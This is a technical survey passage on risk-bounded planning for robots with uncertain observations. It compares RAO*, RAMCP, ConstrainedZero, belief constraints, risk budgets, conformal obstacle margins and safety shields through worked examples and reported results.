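RAO\* finds the best deterministic plan for a fixed number of steps. Santana and colleagues applied it to restoring a power supply and to autonomous science agents. RAO\* expands every possible observation, so it needs finite sets of states, actions and observations. *Vulcan* (2018), which presents a Monte Carlo method for agents that see the true state, notes that good estimates are hard to design for an unfamiliar environment. In the worst case, RAO\* goes through every possible policy.

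Later work adapted RAO\* to autonomous vehicles. *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles* computes a library of manoeuvres in advance, so that an iterative version of RAO\* only has to look them up while the vehicle is driving. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes an extension to actions that take time, since the original model treats each action as a single step.

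### Stopping the search early

A robot may have to act before the search is complete. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018), in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, show why stopping RAO\* early is unsafe. In their example, the risk limit is 2/3. The search stops while one state is still unexplored, and the simplest risk estimate for that state is 0, so the best plan so far appears to have a risk of 1/4. Its true risk is at least 3/4, above the limit, because the unexplored state adds 1/2.

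An estimate of the failure probability that is never too high is useful for discarding actions, since it can't discard a good one by mistake, but it is unsuitable for approving them because it may be too low. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore built an online planner, RAMCP, that takes the opposite approach. It is unrelated to the 2019 planner of the same name, which guarded against uncertainty about the model.

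In RAMCP, the limit applies to the total reward, which must reach a threshold $\tau$ with probability at least $1 - \alpha$; any smaller total counts as a failure. RAMCP runs POMCP's simulations and uses a second tree to save every history that reaches the threshold, along with its exact probability. It assumes that all other histories fail.

Suppose the threshold is −20, so the detour meets it and a fall doesn't. Before any simulation succeeds, RAMCP's upper bound on the risk of scanning first is 1. A simulation in which the scan reads "floor" and the robot crosses safely adds a history with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, which lowers the bound to 0.325. A simulation in which the scan reads "gap" and the robot takes the detour adds another 0.25, which lowers the bound to 0.075. The bound is valid at every stage, so the robot still has an upper limit on the risk if it has to stop planning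 early.

RAMCP then solves a linear program over the saved tree, and the solution may be a randomised choice of action. If the upper bound is still above the limit, RAMCP picks the action with the lowest bound and can report that it has no guarantee. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the chance of missing the threshold is at most the larger of the limit and the upper bound after the first search.

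RAMCP was tested on mazes in which a robot attempts tasks that can earn a reward or incur a penalty. The largest maze had 67,584 states. The robot had 5 seconds for its first decision and 0.1 seconds for each later one, and it ran 1,000 times at each risk limit. Average reward tended to fall as the risk limit tightened, although not at every setting, because the short searches didn't always get close to the best plan. Exact belief updates in the second tree took up much of the computation time.

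Randomising greatly increased RAMCP's average reward. With a limit of 0.41 in the largest maze, the average was 1,167, compared with 645 for a version that couldn't randomise. In a smaller maze with a limit of 0.3, the averages were 696 and 107. RAO\* has the same disadvantage as the version that couldn't randomise, because it searches only for plans that don't randomise.

RAMCP is also another online planner for risk-averse POMDPs that came before the ones that minimise iterated CVaR.

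### Learned failure probabilities in ConstrainedZero

Neither method works well with long tasks and continuous observations. ConstrainedZero (Moss et al., 2024) learns to estimate failure probabilities before the robot starts work. It extends BetaZero, a planner that combines tree search with a neural network. BetaZero's network takes a belief and estimates the future reward and which actions look promising. ConstrainedZero adds a third output, the probability of failing from then on.

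The planner runs many simulated episodes and records at each step whether the robot failed then or later. It then trains the network to predict those results and uses the improved network in the next round of simulations. During a search, the network's estimate replaces the long simulation otherwise needed to see how a plan ends.

The network receives only the mean and standard deviation of the belief. Two beliefs can have the same mean and standard deviation but assign different probabilities to a dangerous state. The network necessarily outputs the same failure probability for both, although the search can still distinguish them in the steps it simulates.

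For each action, the search keeps a running average of the estimated failure probability, $F(b,a)$. It chooses among the actions whose average is at or below a threshold that changes during the search. When it tries an action whose estimate is above the current threshold, it raises the threshold by $\eta(1-\Delta)$, where $\eta$ is a step size. Otherwise it lowers the threshold by $\eta\Delta$. With a 1% limit ($\Delta = 0.01$), one increase therefore takes 99 decreases to undo. The search keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest estimates at that belief, so at least one action is always available. It never selects actions using a threshold stricter than the original limit.

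The threshold can therefore end up looser than the limit the owner set. The update rule comes from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method with a proven long-run guarantee on how often estimates exceed the moving threshold, but not on how often the robot fails. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the threshold with approximate estimates may cause deviations from the target.

They tested the planner on three tasks:

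- **LightDark.** In this one-dimensional version, the agent must stop within one unit of the origin. Stopping elsewhere is a failure.
- **Collision avoidance.** This is the simplified benchmark modelled on ACAS X. A near midair collision is a failure.
- **CO₂ storage.** An operator injects carbon dioxide into porous rock whose shape it doesn't know exactly. Any leak is a failure.

The table gives the share of 100 runs that failed and, in brackets, the average return.

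| Version | LightDark, limit 1% | Collision avoidance, limit 1% | CO₂ storage, limit 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 1% (13.07) | 0% (−0.74) | 5% (2.62) |
| Fixed threshold | 66% (27.47) | 3% (−1.00) | 69% (6.18) |
| Search without the network | 1% (1.86) | 32% (0.00) | 100% (6.87) |
| Learned policy without search | 1% (12.88) | 0% (−0.86) | 6% (2.45) |

The full planner's observed failure rate was at or below the limit in every task, but 100 runs are too few to confirm a 1% limit. One failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and no failures with a true rate of about 3%.

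A fixed threshold led to surprisingly many failures, probably because the published selection rule gives any action above the limit a score of 0. When every action is above the limit, they all tie and the choice is arbitrary. The adaptive threshold avoids this by always admitting the action with the lowest estimated risk. RAMCP's fallback does the same thing more directly.

Most of the benefit seems to come from training rather than from online search. The learned policy alone did almost as well as the full planner, and the difference in return was clearly larger than the statistical error only in collision avoidance.

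### The comparison with tuned penalties

Moss and colleagues ran BetaZero on LightDark with a range of penalties. ConstrainedZero did better than the whole curve of results these penalties produced, and its failure rate and returns varied less. It also needed only one setting, the 1% limit.

ConstrainedZero does save tuning, but its better trade-off is little evidence about penalties in general. Suppose both planners were exact and nothing were discounted. Each penalty would yield a plan with the best possible combination of reward and failure rate. With enough penalties, no other plan, including one chosen to meet a 1% limit, would lie above the lines joining those plans on a graph of reward against failure rate, so nothing could beat BetaZero's curve. ConstrainedZero did beat it, so it probably searched or learned better on this task. One possible reason is that a separate estimate of failure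 is easier to learn than a total in which rare large penalties swamp the other rewards.

### Counting the same hazard twice

ConstrainedZero combines the probability $p$ of failing now with the probability $p'$ of failing later by the formula

$$p + (1-p)\,p'$$

Moss and colleagues state that this assumes the two failures are independent. They also allow a discount on the second term. The formula resembles the recursion in RAO\*, except that RAO\* computes the later probability from a belief that excludes the failed states, while $p'$ comes from the ordinary belief.

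Suppose a floor is rotten with probability 0.1, and a rotten floor gives way at every step. If the floor holds at the first step, it is sound and will hold at the second, so crossing it in two steps has a risk of 0.1. The formula, without the discount, gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. It gives the same answer even if the robot detects when the floor gives way, unless the simulation ends there.

Over more steps the error grows, and it can go in either direction:

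| Situation | True risk | Independence formula |
|---|---|---|
| Rotten floor, 2 steps | 10% | 19% |
| Rotten floor, 10 steps | 10% | 65% |
| Ten unrelated hazards of 10% each | 65% | 65% |
| Ten cells, exactly one with a drop | 100% | 65% |

With a 15% limit, the robot would refuse a rotten-floor crossing that it should accept. With a 70% limit, it would accept a row of cells in which it is certain to fall. Discounting later failures reduces the first error but worsens the second.

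This problem can't appear in two of the three published tests. In LightDark, the agent can fail only by stopping, and in collision avoidance only at the moment of closest approach, so each run has at most one chance to fail. The CO₂ task is more like the rotten floor example, because the same hidden rock determines whether each injection leaks. ConstrainedZero still met the limit there, possibly because the threshold adapts to the estimates, including their errors. An engineer could avoid the error by removing failed particles before simulating the next step, as RAO\* does.

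### Conditions on future beliefs

Zhitnikov and Indelman object to averaging the probability of safety over future observations, and give an example with three equally likely observations. The robot has a 10% chance of being safe after the first and is certain to be safe after either of the others. The average is 70%, so the plan meets a chance constraint that requires a 70% chance of safety, even though one of the three observations leaves the robot in great danger.

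In its general form, the constraint that they propose instead is

$$P\big[\,\phi(b_t) \ge \delta \text{ at every step } t\,\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

When the aim is safety, $\phi(b)$ is the probability that the current state is safe. With $\delta = 0.7$ and $\epsilon = 0$, the constraint rules out the plan in the example, because one of the three beliefs fails the test. The function $\phi$ can also be another quantity, such as the CVaR of the distance into an unsafe area. A related version of the constraint adds up a quantity along the plan. With this version, a robot could use the expected information gain to decide when to stop exploring.

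RAO\*, as Zhitnikov and Indelman describe it, partly addresses their objection by applying the limit at every belief from which the robot still has to act, which is stricter than limiting the whole plan. With an 8% limit, the scanning plan passes at the start with a risk of 7.5%, but it fails after a "floor" reading, when entering has a risk of 10%. However, the risk at each belief is still an average over whatever the robot observes after that.

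The belief constraint is easier to compute than a chance constraint. A chance constraint uses beliefs that exclude failed states, while the reward uses ordinary beliefs, so a planner must handle two sets of observation probabilities. Zhitnikov and Indelman do this for chance constraints by building one tree and reweighting its observations. Their belief constraint uses the same beliefs as the reward. It also lets a planner stop checking a plan early. If the planner samples 100 sequences of observations with $\epsilon = 0.05$, it can accept the plan once 95 have passed or reject it once six have failed. With $\epsilon = 0$, it can reject the plan after a single failure. In their simulations, planning with the belief constraint was much faster than planning with a chance constraint and led to a similar number of collisions. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief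 Space Planning* applies this kind of constraint in a search that can stop at any time.

Zhitnikov and Indelman also consider it an advantage that their constraint doesn't get harder to meet as the plan gets longer, but the robot's owner may see this as a weakness. Suppose every belief along a 50-step plan is 99% safe, and the hazards at different steps are independent. The plan satisfies the constraint with $\delta = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0$, yet the robot fails at some point in about 39% of runs. A chance constraint gets harder to meet as the plan gets longer because the robot has more opportunities to fail.

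Adding a permanent record of failure to the state can remove this gap. Once a robot falls, it stays in an unsafe state, so the final belief reflects the risk of the whole run.

### Carrying a risk budget from one search to the next

An online planner applies its limit again in every search. Suppose the limit is 1%, the robot replans 100 times, and each plan uses its whole 1% on the next step. Every search meets the limit, but the chance of at least one failure is

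$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

This is the worst case. The total probability of failure may stay low if each plan puts its risk far in the future and the robot keeps finding safer routes before it gets there, but the limit in each search doesn't ensure that it will.

A risk budget fixes the total instead. The robot starts with a budget $\Delta$ for the whole task. After it takes a step with risk $r$ and survives, the budget becomes

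$$\Delta' = \frac{\Delta - r}{1 - r}$$

A robot with a 5% budget that survives a risk of $r = 1\%$ has $(0.05 - 0.01)/(1 - 0.01)$, or about 4.04%, left. Dividing by $1-r$ accounts for the robot having survived.

The planner also has to divide the budget among the observations it might receive. In the earlier door example, the robot turned back at the open door because it applied its original 5% limit again. With a risk budget, the planner assigns nothing to the locked door, where the robot takes the detour anyway, and 0.05/0.5 = 10% to the open door. This covers the 10% risk of entering, so the robot enters as planned. RAMCP divides the budget this way, using a linear program to calculate how much risk the plan takes after each observation. That figure becomes the limit for the next search.

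The simplest way to divide a risk budget over time is to split it evenly. A 1% total over 100 steps allows about 0.01% per step. That limit would keep the robot out of a corridor with a 0.5% risk even if the other 99 steps carried no risk. *Risk-Bounded Dynamic Scheduling of Temporal Plans*, a doctoral thesis from MIT, compared an even split with a method that moves risk to the constraints that need it. The flexible method solved a further 10% of the benchmark scenarios.

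A robot with a risk budget may use up what remains of it for a small gain, which its owner may not expect. For example, if the robot reaches its last corridor with a 4% chance of failure still allowed, it can take a 4% risk to avoid a short detour, because the objective gives no reward for leaving risk unused. This behaviour is optimal for the stated problem, but adding a failure penalty to the reward would discourage it.

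### Limits learned from real runs

Other recent methods adjust a robot's caution based on what happens when it runs. In *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation*, Arief, Akarma and Irfan (2026) plan routes through a warehouse where the robot may bump into moving obstacles. They increase the cost of each step by a multiplier times $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the estimated chance of contact. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total of these terms along a route depends on the chance of completing it without contact. An ordinary shortest-path algorithm can then weigh distance against safety.

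After each trip, the robot raises the multiplier if it made contact and lowers it slightly if it didn't. In the experiments, this kept the contact rate within budgets that differed by a factor of about 100. The limit holds on average over many trips, so a particular route may exceed it. The robot also sees its true state. Using the same sum for the rotten floor would again count one hazard several times.

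Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, limit the probability of failure when the robot's model is wrong. They run planned routes on the real robot and record the largest distance between its predicted and actual positions in each planning problem. For a 5% failure limit, they choose a margin that covers about 95% of these errors and enlarge every obstacle by that amount. Any planned route that avoids the enlarged obstacles then meets the limit on the real robot.

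The method needs at least 19 test problems for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit, because the margin is infinite with fewer. The guarantee applies to the average failure rate over problems like those the robot has practised on, so a robot that always fails in one building out of 20 and never fails in the others would satisfy a 5% limit. Like the warehouse planner, the method assumes that the robot knows its position.

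Researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) are working on the partially observable case for rovers. Their planner must complete a task with at least a specified probability. The task can combine several conditions, such as reaching a science target without first running down the battery. They plan to demonstrate the planner on a robot in the Mars Yard, JPL's outdoor test area.

### Shields and the cost of a zero limit

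A shield blocks every action that could lead to a failure and leaves the planner to choose among the rest. This amounts to a chance constraint that limits the probability of failure to zero. Chatterjee and colleagues treat the problem in *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* as the zero-risk case of their own. That paper's method finds the strategies that always keep the total reward above a threshold, then looks among them for the one with the highest expected reward.

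With a limit of zero, only the set of possible states matters, not their probabilities. A shield can therefore compute in advance which sets are safe. It starts with every set that contains no failure state. It then removes any set from which every action might lead to a failure or to a set already removed, and repeats this until nothing changes. The shield permits any action that keeps the robot within the remaining sets.

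The repetition is necessary because a harmless action can leave the robot with no safe options. Suppose a one-way door leads to a landing with two exits, and either might hide a drop. Walking through the door can't cause a fall, but the shield has to block it. The number of sets grows quickly with the number of states, and a problem with 20 states has about a million.

A zero limit rules out any action that might lead to failure, however small the chance. The corridor's scanner sometimes reads "floor" over a drop, so no number of "floor" readings can guarantee that the corridor is safe. If the chance of a drop starts at 25% and the scanner's errors are independent, ten "floor" readings in a row reduce it to about 1 in 177,000, but the shield still blocks the robot. If the detour also has a 0.2% chance of a fall, the shield blocks that too, and the robot has to abandon its errand. If abandoning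 the errand also carries some risk, no action is left, and the robot needs a fallback, such as choosing the action with the lowest risk, as RAMCP does.

A small positive limit restores most of these options. With a limit of 0.1%, the robot can enter the corridor after six "floor" readings in a row. However, the planner then needs probabilities again, and estimating such small ones takes many particles or importance sampling.

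Like every other criterion computed only from the belief, a shield lets the robot enter if the engineer left drops out of the model.
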